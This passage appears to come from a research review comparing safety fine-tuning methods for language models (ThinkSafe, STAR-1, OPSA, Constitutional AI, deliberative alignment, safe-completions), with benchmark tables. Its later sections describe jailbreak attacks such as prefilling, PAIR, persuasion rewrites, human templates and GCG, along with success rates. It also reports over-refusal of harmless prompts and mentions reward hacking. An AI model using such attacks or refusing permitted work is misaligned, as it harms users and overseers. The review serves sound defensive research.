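A low KL divergence does not show that a model is safe. The untrained model has a divergence of zero from itself, and it complies. The lemma only ranks targets that have already passed the filter. *ThinkSafe* does include a safety guarantee that a trained model gives a rejected answer with probability at most 1 − e^(−δ), where δ is the KL divergence from the target to the trained model. This guarantee applies equally to a teacher's filtered answers. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect self-generated data to preserve a model's other abilities,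 but no reason to expect better refusals from it.

Even the argument about abilities is limited. Filtering alone can change the average score on harmless prompts by at most the share of answers it rejects, which is 0.7 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. Imperfect training can add at most √(δ/2), where δ is summed over a whole answer that may run to thousands of tokens. A total of only 0.02 nats would allow it to add 10 percentage points. The result also covers only prompts like those in the training data.

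### ThinkSafe compared with outside data

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with several existing datasets and methods, three of which represent the main kinds of outside data.

For SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model answer 50,000 prompts five times each. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard accepted all five answers, then stored one of the five at random. Lee and colleagues, however, say the answers came from the much larger R1.

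*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) selects its data more strictly. Wang and colleagues wrote a safety policy for each of eight kinds of harm, and DeepSeek-R1 used the relevant policy to reason about and answer each of 41,000 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and Wang and colleagues chose 1,000 of these, balancing topics and sources.

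The DirectRefusal dataset from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains no real reasoning. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it consists of 1,000 existing refusals, each preceded by the same thought, "I should not answer this question!"

Each cell in the table gives the mean harmful-response rate on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, then over-refusal on XSTest, then mean pass@1 on four reasoning benchmarks, all in percent:

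| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 / 5.2 / 45.0 | 26.0 / 0.4 / 76.1 | 52.0 / 0.4 / 67.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 30.7 / 83.6 / 40.6 | 18.1 / 37.6 / 78.0 | 21.9 / 50.0 / 62.9 |
| SafeChain | 60.4 / 0.0 / 39.9 | 38.9 / 1.2 / 78.7 | 44.4 / 1.6 / 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 48.4 / 22.4 / 41.7 | 18.3 / 6.8 / 78.6 | 14.1 / 12.0 / 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 37.4 / 6.4 / 44.0 | 5.6 / 1.2 / 78.4 | 24.9 / 1.6 / 67.6 |

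ThinkSafe has the best safety average on six of the seven models in the main experiments. On the seventh, R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 and DirectRefusal both led to fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe, but with more over-refusal and reasoning scores about three to five points lower. DirectRefusal also led to fewer harmful answers on Qwen3-0.6B, but the trained model also refused most harmless prompts.

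The Qwen3-8B results don't fit the theory neatly. Reasoning improved after every kind of training, and ThinkSafe scored slightly below SafeChain and STAR-1. Its advantage was in safety, which the KL argument does not predict. ThinkSafe also did well on larger models. On Qwen3-32B, it reduced the safety average (lower is safer) from 19.7% to 5.6% and left reasoning almost unchanged.

SafeChain is a weak baseline for safety, which is one reason these results do not show that outside data are inherently worse. Training Qwen3-8B on SafeChain raised its harmful-response rate on StrongReject from 4.5% to 39%. Jiang and colleagues had already found that the source of the training answers made a large difference. The 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model answered 53.4% of StrongReject prompts safely after training on SafeChain, and 95.2% after training on GPT-3.5's answers to the same training prompts.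 However, training on GPT-3.5's answers also lowered its score on one coding benchmark from 39.3% to 14.5%.

STAR-1 also gave much better results when its developers used it. Wang and colleagues reported that the same R1-Distill model gave safe answers to 99.0% of StrongReject prompts after training, compared with 52% in the rerun by Lee and colleagues. Wang and colleagues updated all the model's weights and always took the most likely token during testing, whereas the rerun used LoRA and sampled its answers.

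The amount of training also differed. With eight examples per update, five passes over STAR-1's 1,000 examples make 625 updates, while three passes over ThinkSafe's data make almost 15,000. Lee and colleagues checked the effect of data volume for SafePath, which fixes only an opening phrase about safety. On Qwen3-8B, SafePath's safety average was 20.7% with its original 400 examples and 11.5% with ThinkSafe's full set of prompts, compared with 4.5% for ThinkSafe. More data therefore closed over half of the gap, and a similar control for STAR-1 might have changed its comparison with ThinkSafe too.

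### Steering compared with more sampling

Lee and colleagues also tested whether filtering works without steering. They sampled five answers per prompt from the uninstructed model and, like Jiang and colleagues, kept a prompt only if all five were safe. On Qwen3-8B this gave a safety average of 21.3% (lower is better), slightly worse than the untrained model's 19.6%.

The rule that all five sampled answers must be safe explains much of this failure. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability α, the rule keeps that prompt with probability α⁵. This is 59% for a prompt the model answers safely nine times in ten, but one in 100,000 for a prompt it answers safely one time in ten. Requiring only one safe answer out of five would have kept the second prompt 41% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that this filter selects the wrong prompts, but not how well unsteered sampling would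 work with a better rule and more attempts. Unsteered sampling would avoid the distortion from steering, but might need hundreds of attempts for the requests that matter most.

Reinforcement learning faces a similar shortage. If a model complies with a request 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight rollouts will contain no refusal to reward. A graded score from the classifier still gives some signal, because some bad answers are worse than others. On-policy distillation avoids the problem because the instructed teacher corrects every token, even when the student never refuses. Lee and colleagues compared both with ThinkSafe on Qwen3-0.6B:

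| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL loss | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

The ThinkSafe times include generating the data. The second row changes only the training on harmless prompts, where the model learns to match the frozen model's full set of probabilities for each next token instead of copying its sampled words. That version was safer than on-policy self-distillation and nearly equal in reasoning, and it took less than a tenth of the time. The comparison covers only the smallest model and one setting for each method, so it is better evidence that a fixed dataset can give good results in little time than that fresh rollouts have no benefit.

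### When steering or the filter fails

Steering is less reliable when the model does not treat a request as harmful. *Safety for Whom?* applied the ThinkSafe recipe to political persuasion, using Qwen3-8B and a filter, WildGuard, that checked for refusals. The first attempt produced no accepted refusal for 19.9% of about 40,000 prompts. Repeated sampling with progressively stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%. Part of the difference from ThinkSafe's low rejection rates may come from the filter, since Llama Guard can rate an answer safe even when it complies with a political request.

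After training on the completed set of refusals, the model refused 85% of harmful political prompts, up from 9%. It also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, which shows why ThinkSafe includes answers to harmless prompts. These answers seem to work best when the model writes them itself. In a separate comparison, replacing SafeChain's answers to harmless prompts with the model's own reduced over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%, though the two datasets also differed in other ways.

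Each harmful answer that the filter wrongly accepts becomes an example for the model to copy. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, Llama Guard agreed with human judges on 88.2% of 272 answers from reasoning models. Suppose a filter misses one harmful answer in ten. If the model complies 90% of the time, 47% of the accepted answers will be harmful. If steering reduces compliance to 10%, the dataset will be larger and only about 1% of it will be harmful.

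Neither steering nor a harmfulness filter removes unnecessary refusals. If someone has mislabelled a harmless prompt as harmful, the steering instruction will make the model refuse, and Llama Guard will accept the refusal because it contains nothing unsafe.

Lee and colleagues also checked how much their results depended on using Llama Guard as both filter and judge. The harmful-response rate on Qwen3-8B was 5.7% when they filtered with WildGuard and 5.6% with Llama Guard. This makes overfitting to one filter less likely, but Llama Guard still judged the answers, so harmful answers that both classifiers miss would not appear in the results.

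Discarding the unsafe answers that a filter catches can waste the most useful examples. Fine-tuning a model for other tasks, such as mathematics, can weaken its earlier safety training, and Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) studied how to prevent this in *GR-SAP*. They had each model write safety-related requests and answer them, then made these examples 10% of the fine-tuning data. Without any safety data, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 6.3% of the time, averaged over five tasks. With the model's own examples, the rate was 6.0% when they left unsafe answers in, 5.0% when they removed them, and 0.6% when they revised them into safe ones. Fewer than a tenth of the generated answers were unsafe, but up to half of the safety examples came from these revised answers.

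The model's own data did not always work better than public data. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers 12.8% of the time after training with the public safety dataset AEGIS, compared with 13.7% with self-generated examples. Using more self-generated data could also make a model less safe. When Fang and colleagues raised its share from 10% to 30% while training Llama-3-8B on mathematics, the harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak rose from 0.9% to 8.1%.

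## How have AI developers used model samples in safety training?

Companies that train large models generally use both written refusals and the model's own answers, usually at different stages. People now write fewer of the answers and more of the rules for judging them. The companies' reports are good evidence of these practices but weaker evidence of which ones work, because companies introducing a new pipeline usually change the prompts, the answers, the grader and often the underlying model all at once.

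### From written answers to revisions and comparisons

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how Anthropic trained a model on corrected versions of harmful answers. They started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and used it as follows:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. When a user asks for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
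2. The software asks the model what is harmful about its answer, and the model writes a critique.
3. The software asks for a rewrite, and the model produces a revision, which in this case advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. The model critiques and revises again until there are four revisions. Each round uses one of 16 written principles, drawn at random.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and all the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

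People wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and a pretrained model generated another 140,335. People also wrote the principles and a few worked examples, but none of the revisions. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and in larger models, asking for a revision without a critique first worked about as well.

In the supervised stage of "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", Bai and colleagues trained a pretrained model on revisions written by a model already trained to be helpful. The data were therefore off-policy from the start, although the paper presents the method as self-improvement. The researchers wanted this stage to give reinforcement learning a better starting point, so that the model would need less trial and error to find harmless answers.

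In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, were used to train a preference model that scored answers during reinforcement learning. The model's own samples therefore helped to train the preference model, rather than serving as answers to copy. Bai and colleagues took the pairs from the model they were about to train because they suspected that the preference model would work better on answers like those it had already seen, at least early in training.

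Crowdworkers judged the model trained on revisions less harmful than the helpful model, but more harmful than one trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm. After reinforcement learning, they judged the revision-trained model less harmful than both. This result does not isolate the effect of self-revision, because the human-feedback model started from a different checkpoint and its training labels often favoured evasive replies, whereas the final test told crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained their objections. Too much reinforcement learning also made the revision-trained model harsh or led it to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

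For the model in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote prompts that might provoke unsafe behaviour, then wrote safe answers for the model to copy. Meta stopped collecting these answers after a few thousand because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. After that, annotators still wrote the prompts but compared two sampled answers instead of writing one. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe, so annotators were only choosing the less harmful one.

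Meta collected new comparisons every week, using the latest versions of the model, because a reward model can quickly become inaccurate when the answers it scores change. It then used rejection sampling, fine-tuning the chat model on the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt. The final version was also trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The third version became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems, because it learned only from the second version's answers. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reported that this solved the problem, but gave no figures.

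Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model generated answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller models learned from its answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Qi and colleagues found vulnerable to prefilled answers, learned from both human demonstrations and a larger model's samples, so its vulnerability is not clear evidence against either kind of data.

### Writing with the policy in view

Before ThinkSafe's refusal steering, Meta used a similar method called context distillation for *Llama 2*. Meta's instructions were more general, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", and were also removed before training. Safety scores rose further when the instruction named the kind of harm and included a template for a good answer.

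Context distillation helped most on prompts that the model had handled badly. It could make good answers vaguer, and it caused more false refusals on harmless prompts. Meta therefore used it only for adversarial prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. Unlike ThinkSafe's filter, Meta's also checks whether steering improved the answer.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) replaced the short instruction with the text of a safety policy. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. To make the safety data, OpenAI gave a reasoning model each prompt together with the policy for that type of harm, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining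 reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model learns both the rules and how to act on them. Constitutional AI uses its principles to shape the training data but doesn't include them in the text the model is trained on.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the same reward model scored the model's answers. People wrote the policies but none of the training answers. The resulting model, o1, did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks from StrongReject and at answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. Since o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety data, the comparison can't show how much of its advantage came from this method.

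Reflection, an AI company, adapted the method for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model with the policy in its prompt wrote several candidate answers, including reasoning, for each request. A judge model discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers as general thinking about safety, because Reflection wanted Beam to reason about the policy's principles without reciting them. OpenAI, by contrast, had wanted its model to learn the policy's content from the reasoning.

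The rewriting also means the final text is not a plain sample from either model. The argument in *ThinkSafe* implies that moving the text away from what the trained model would write could make that model somewhat less capable, but the right edit might be worth that loss.

The table shows who wrote the data for supervised fine-tuning in each pipeline:

| Data | Prompt | Answer | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
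| Llama 2 demonstrations | Annotators | Annotators | None |
| Constitutional AI revisions | People and a pretrained model | The helpful model | The helpful model, following a principle |
| Llama 2 context distillation | Annotators | The chat model, with a safety instruction | A reward model chooses between the new and original answers |
| Deliberative alignment | A collection sorted by type of harm | A reasoning model, shown the policy | A reward model filters |
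| Beam | Attacks that worked on earlier versions, among others | A model shown the policy | A judge filters, then a second model rewrites the reasoning |

Some of Beam's examples are conversations in which the assistant has already given a harmful answer. Reflection trained the model only on the last turn, where the assistant refuses to go further. These examples resemble the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, except that the refusal starts in a new turn instead of partway through an answer. Reflection expected this training to help against attacks that prefill the model's answer.

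### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

All these methods leave open what the model should do with a request that has both innocent and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. The model gave full specifications when a question about igniting a firework compound from a distance read like an engineering problem, but refused when a user asked for the same information in more suspicious-sounding words. Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training had taught o3 to judge the apparent intention behind the request, even though the danger lay in the content of the answer.

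Their alternative, safe-completion training, builds on deliberative alignment. In the supervised stage, the model sees the policy and chooses between answering fully, giving only general information, and refusing with an explanation and a suggestion of something else. As before, a judge filters the answers and the policy is absent from the training prompts. In reinforcement learning, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and helpfulness (h). The reward is

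r = h × s

An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative. Suppose that, for the burglary request, full instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that suggests calling a locksmith might score 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. The model therefore gets more reward for more useful refusals, but none for clearly unsafe instructions, however useful they are.

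OpenAI tested this in a controlled experiment with two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse and the other learned to give safe completions. Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5, which used safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. For each comparison, reviewers outside OpenAI read pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from ChatGPT traffic, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

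| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training also reduced the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third. In automatic grading of answers to about 9,000 prompts, it improved safety when the user's intention was unclear and made little difference when the request was plainly harmless or malicious. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, it led to slightly more unsafe answers, although Yuan and colleagues think these were probably less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

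Helpfulness on malicious prompts improved by more than one point on the same scale, but part of that gain comes from how OpenAI measured it. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, so a model trained to refuse is unlikely to score well. The reviewers' preferences are better evidence that the new answers were more useful, because they did not depend on that scale.

This experiment changed which behaviour training encouraged, in both the supervised and reinforcement learning stages. It is much better controlled than a comparison of released models, but it does not test whether models learn better from their own answers, because OpenAI's refusal training already used sampled answers and rewarded correct refusals. It shows that rewarding only refusals can make a model less helpful without making it safer. Training on written refusals could have the same effect.

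### Attacking each new version of the model

Reflection built its safety data in rounds. In each round, it trained a model, generated prompts to make the model either answer harmfully or refuse a harmless request, and added the prompts that worked to the data for the next round. The procedure resembles DAgger, but it collects requests the model handles badly, so the training answers can still lack the bad openings the model would write.

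Reflection separately trained a version of Beam to serve as its alignment and safety teacher. In the final version, safety examples made up only 1.6% of the teacher's supervised data. It is hard to infer from this share alone how much safety training a model needs, because Reflection selected the examples in each round to address the previous model's weaknesses.

Reflection then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning. Safety tasks made up 5% of the mixture, with five harmful tasks for each harmless one. Their prompts came from Reflection's synthetic data, human writers at outside vendors, and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. A judge model rewarded the teacher for answering harmless requests and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones. For disguised requests, the judge also received the original intention behind the request, but the teacher did not. Reflection dropped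 tasks that the teacher already handled reliably after supervised training, to focus reinforcement learning on the remaining failures.

Finally, Reflection used on-policy distillation to combine the safety teacher with another teacher trained for coding, reasoning and work with software tools. It measured the changes with its own conversational safety test:

| Stage | Relative change in refusing harmful requests | Relative change in answering harmless ones |
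|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Combining the teachers | −4.4% | +9.9% |

If each change is relative to the stage before, the final model refused harmful requests about 3.5% more often than the supervised model and answered harmless ones about 1.6% less often. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers did not prevent over-refusal, perhaps partly because most of the safety tasks were harmful. On-policy distillation reversed most of the increase in over-refusal, but it also reversed about half of the gain in refusals of harmful requests. The final stage also introduced the second teacher, so these figures cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the teacher.

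Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests in the test and answered 81.5% of the harmless ones. The judge used in training followed a scoring rule similar to the test's, so the model may do less well under a different standard. In an early version of the project, Reflection ran one comparison that kept the data and recipe fixed and increased the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters. The larger teacher's over-refusal was 48.7% lower in relative terms, but the teacher's handling of harmful requests was slightly weaker. Model size alone can therefore change over-refusal as much as many changes to training data do, which is another reason not to compare pipelines across different models.

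### Changing the reward but not the prompts

OpenAI's 2026 study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, comes closer to isolating a cause. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether rewarding good behaviour in everyday situations would improve a model's behaviour elsewhere. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and 12 subject areas, such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote conversations that tested one trait in one area, and each came with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, an engineer wants to update the software on 620 warehouse robots just to make their lights brighter before a visit, and a good answer proposes the least risky workable plan.

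The model answered the conversations itself instead of copying written answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded answers that met the criteria. These conversations made up 5% of its training, and ordinary reinforcement learning data made up the rest. The baseline model was trained with the same amount of computing power, but only on ordinary data.

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models on 53 tests built independently of the training data, covering deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), safety and health. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and its losses on three. On the 16 tests based on real user data, its average gain was only 3.6 points. This may be a better guide to the benefit in ordinary use, although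 these tests also covered a different mix of behaviours.

Another version was trained only on the health conversations. It did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, including tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

The most informative control used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This version showed no significant gain over the baseline on any of ten representative tests, whereas the version rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on which answers the training rewarded, and could not be explained by the prompts alone or by the model answering them itself.

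The study had no comparison group trained on written answers to the same conversations, so it does not show that sampling was necessary. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that training on documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour improved alignment more than training on demonstrations alone.

The new model refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% compared with 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday conversations. These extra refusals do not explain the whole improvement, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused. It also matched or exceeded the baseline on the science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following tests they used.

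The improvements partly survived attempts to undo them. Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the new model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to act as a good adviser helped both models about equally, so the new model had not become harder to steer in general. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice also lowered the new model's scores less than a comparison model's, especially on tests unrelated to medicine. But the comparison model had not been through this round of reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewarding beneficial traits.

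## Must the model keep generating new answers during training?

ThinkSafe avoids the style mismatch that comes with another model's refusals, but it leaves a prefix mismatch. Its dataset stays fixed while the model changes, so training corrects text that the model no longer writes. Fu and colleagues argue that this prefix mismatch causes part of the remaining safety tax, and they designed OPSA to remove the mismatch by sampling new answers throughout training.

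### Why a reward alone may give no signal

Reinforcement learning also samples new answers throughout training, but with GRPO the model learns only from score differences within a group of answers to the same prompt. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

If a model refuses the burglary request with probability 0.01 and the software samples eight answers, the chance that all eight comply is 0.99⁸, or 92%. The software would need 69 samples for an even chance of seeing at least one refusal. If the probability of refusal rises to 0.3, only 6% of groups of eight contain no refusals. When training has nearly succeeded and the model refuses 99% of the time, the opposite problem appears. 92% of groups contain only refusals, so training rarely penalises the one answer in a hundred that complies, which an attacker could find by retrying.

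GRPO can still improve models that already refuse some harmful requests, as most released models do, because they can generalise from those refusals. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, sampling only four answers per request, and its share of safe answers to harmful requests rose from 54% to 84%. The lack of a training signal is mainly a problem for requests that the model almost always answers.

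A teacher's probabilities provide a signal even when the student never refuses. Suppose the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.99 and "I" a probability of 0.01 at the start of its answer, while the instructed teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the loss is KL(teacher‖student), the update raises the student's score for "I" in proportion to 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89, whichever word the student sampled. If the loss is KL(student‖teacher) instead, the student's own probabilities weight the update, and the push towards "I" is only 0.07.

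### How OPSA chooses its teacher

For a request x, OPSA samples an answer y from the student and minimises

Σₜ D(p_T(· | c, x, y₍<t₎), p_S(· | x, y₍<t₎))

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, y₍<t₎ is the part of the student's answer before that token, and c is the instruction that only the teacher receives. In the main experiments, D is the average of the KL divergences in both directions. The software samples answers to 128 prompts at a time and makes two updates from them, so no answer is more than one update old.

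The method depends on the instruction, because a teacher that complies with harmful requests despite it provides no correction. To compare instructions before training, Fu and colleagues measured the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests where adding the instruction changes the untrained model's answer from unsafe to safe. They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates that varied in strength, length and wording. On three small models, a mild instruction to "refuse silently" had flip rates of 9% to 19%, compared with 54% to 78% for the one they chose. The chosen instruction allows only a brief refusal and forbids the teacher from offering a safer version or discussing the topic academically.

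They then trained the three models with a weak, a medium and a strong instruction, using 96 harmful prompts and varying numbers of harmless ones. Qwen3-0.6B's harmful-response rate on HarmBench was 73% with the weak instruction, 11% with the medium one and 5% with the strong one. On all three models, average harmfulness fell as the flip rate rose, although three instructions are too few to establish a general rule.

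The flip rate does not measure how the model responds to harmless requests. Fu and colleagues report that over-refusal did not increase with the flip rate, but their detailed results show a large increase on WildBenign, the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of these prompts after training with the weak instruction and about 24% after training with the strong one. The chosen instruction also teaches the model to refuse curtly, which OpenAI's safe-completion training tries to avoid. OPSA's safety score would not detect this, because it counts a bare refusal and a helpful one as equally safe.

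### Where the correction falls

Fu and colleagues examined which tokens the teacher corrects. They took 500 answers that the untrained Qwen3-0.6B gave to harmful prompts and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the instructed teacher's. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and had mostly disappeared after token 30. It was especially high at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and at formatting that begins a structured answer, such as a title.

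ThinkSafe reduced the divergence at several of these words but left more of it in the formatting and in alternative spellings of the same openings, where OPSA matched the teacher more closely. OPSA's closer match is partly due to the test, which measures divergence from the same teacher that OPSA trains the student to match. The finding is therefore better evidence that safety corrections are concentrated in a few places than that OPSA makes those corrections better.

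### OPSA compared with ThinkSafe

Fu and colleagues trained each of five models once with each method, using prompts from SafeChain. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for ThinkSafe first and OPSA second. Reasoning covers three mathematics and science tests and two coding tests.

| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Safety score (higher is better) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
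| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0 / 15.4 | 14.8 / 6.4 | 82.7 / 88.2 | 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 11.9 | 89.9 / 92.9 | 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 / 1.9 | 8.1 / 6.2 | 96.1 / 96.4 | 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0 / 32.3 | 13.9 / 6.3 | 69.2 / 78.1 | 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 4.1 | 90.8 / 93.1 | 71.1 / 71.8 |

Averaged over the five models, OPSA scored 4.00 points higher than ThinkSafe in safety and 3.04 points higher in reasoning. The average safety score was 67.2 before training, 85.7 with ThinkSafe and 89.7 with OPSA, so training on ThinkSafe's fixed dataset produced about four-fifths of OPSA's improvement. The average reasoning score fell by 3.5 points with ThinkSafe and by 0.4 with OPSA.

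OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on several tests. Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of WildBenign's harmless prompts after OPSA, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers slightly more often after OPSA on all three harmfulness tests. R1-Distill-8B's harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak was 12.7% after OPSA and 7.9% after ThinkSafe, and its score on MBPP, a coding test, was five points lower after OPSA. More than half of OPSA's average reasoning gain came from HumanEval, another coding test, which has only 164 problems. Without HumanEval, the gain would be 1.6 points.

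The ThinkSafe models in this comparison also differ from the original ones. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, whereas Fu and colleagues updated all the weights for every method. Full-parameter training seems to have made ThinkSafe safer but more damaging to reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, changed only from 72.5% to 72.4% with LoRA, but fell from 79.1% to 69.8% with full-parameter training. The two teams' test settings differed, but OPSA's reasoning advantage may come partly from how Fu and colleagues trained ThinkSafe.

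OPSA's safety advantage did not depend on a large dataset. On the two smallest models, it beat ThinkSafe at every dataset size from 10% to 100% of the prompts. With only a tenth of the prompts, Qwen3-0.6B scored 8.3 points higher after OPSA than after ThinkSafe, and R1-Distill-1.5B scored 5.5 points higher.

### Protection that depends on the attack

Fu and colleagues also tested the trained models with four kinds of attack on 159 harmful tasks. Prefilling puts a compliant sentence at the start of the model's reasoning. PAIR uses another model to keep rewriting a request in response to the target's answers. PAP rewrites the request with persuasion techniques, and the last attack uses 113 jailbreak templates written by people. The table gives the mean ASR, again with ThinkSafe first and OPSA second:

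| Model | Prefilling | PAIR | PAP | Human templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7 / 2.3 | 25.8 / 33.8 | 5.0 / 6.1 | 12.8 / 9.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 17.2 | 6.6 / 2.3 | 21.5 / 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2 / 0.0 | 8.6 / 12.8 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 1.4 / 0.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 14.3 / 3.6 | 34.8 / 25.8 | 9.6 / 9.6 | 26.1 / 31.5 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 8.2 / 0.4 | 18.0 / 20.5 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 10.8 / 20.9 |

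OPSA defended better against prefilling on every model, as one would expect from training that corrects the model after its own compliant openings. But the attack was mild. It inserted one harmless sentence about providing clear instructions, whereas other researchers have prefilled hundreds of tokens of a harmful answer.

Against PAIR, OPSA was worse on three of the five models. A lot of risk could also remain even when the average attack success rate was low. After OPSA, human templates succeeded against Qwen3-8B only 0.7% of the time, but an attacker who made all 339 attempts on each task would complete 61.6% of the tasks. This was still substantially better than ThinkSafe, for which the figure was 90.6%.

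One later result is less favourable. Liu and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B with GCG, which searches for a string that makes the model open with a harmful answer instead of its reasoning. The original model resisted the attack on 79 of 100 prompts, the ThinkSafe version on 88 and the OPSA version on only 63. Correcting the opening tokens during training evidently does not ensure protection from an attacker who can optimise a prompt to change those tokens.

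### Fresh answers or a richer correction?

*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes how to isolate the effect of training on fresh answers. It writes distillation from an instructed teacher as a single loss with two versions that differ only in which model samples the answers. The instructed teacher samples them in the off-policy version, and the uninstructed student does in the on-policy version.

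OPSA and ThinkSafe also differ in other ways. OPSA's student learns from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, while ThinkSafe's student copies one sampled token at a time. Both methods use an instruction for harmful requests, but only OPSA uses one for harmless requests too. Either difference could explain part of the gain. When Lee and colleagues added a KL loss on harmless prompts to ThinkSafe, their smallest model performed about as well as it did with on-policy self-distillation.

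*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test. It studies whether a model can inherit safety from a teacher with safety built into its pretraining. Two versions of the student, SmolLM2-1.7B, learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities, one on text it sampled itself (on-policy) and the other on text the teacher sampled (off-policy). They were almost equally safe at first, with ASRs of 0.16% and 0.31% respectively. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the ASR rose to 5.16% for the on-policy student and 15.47% for the off-policy student.

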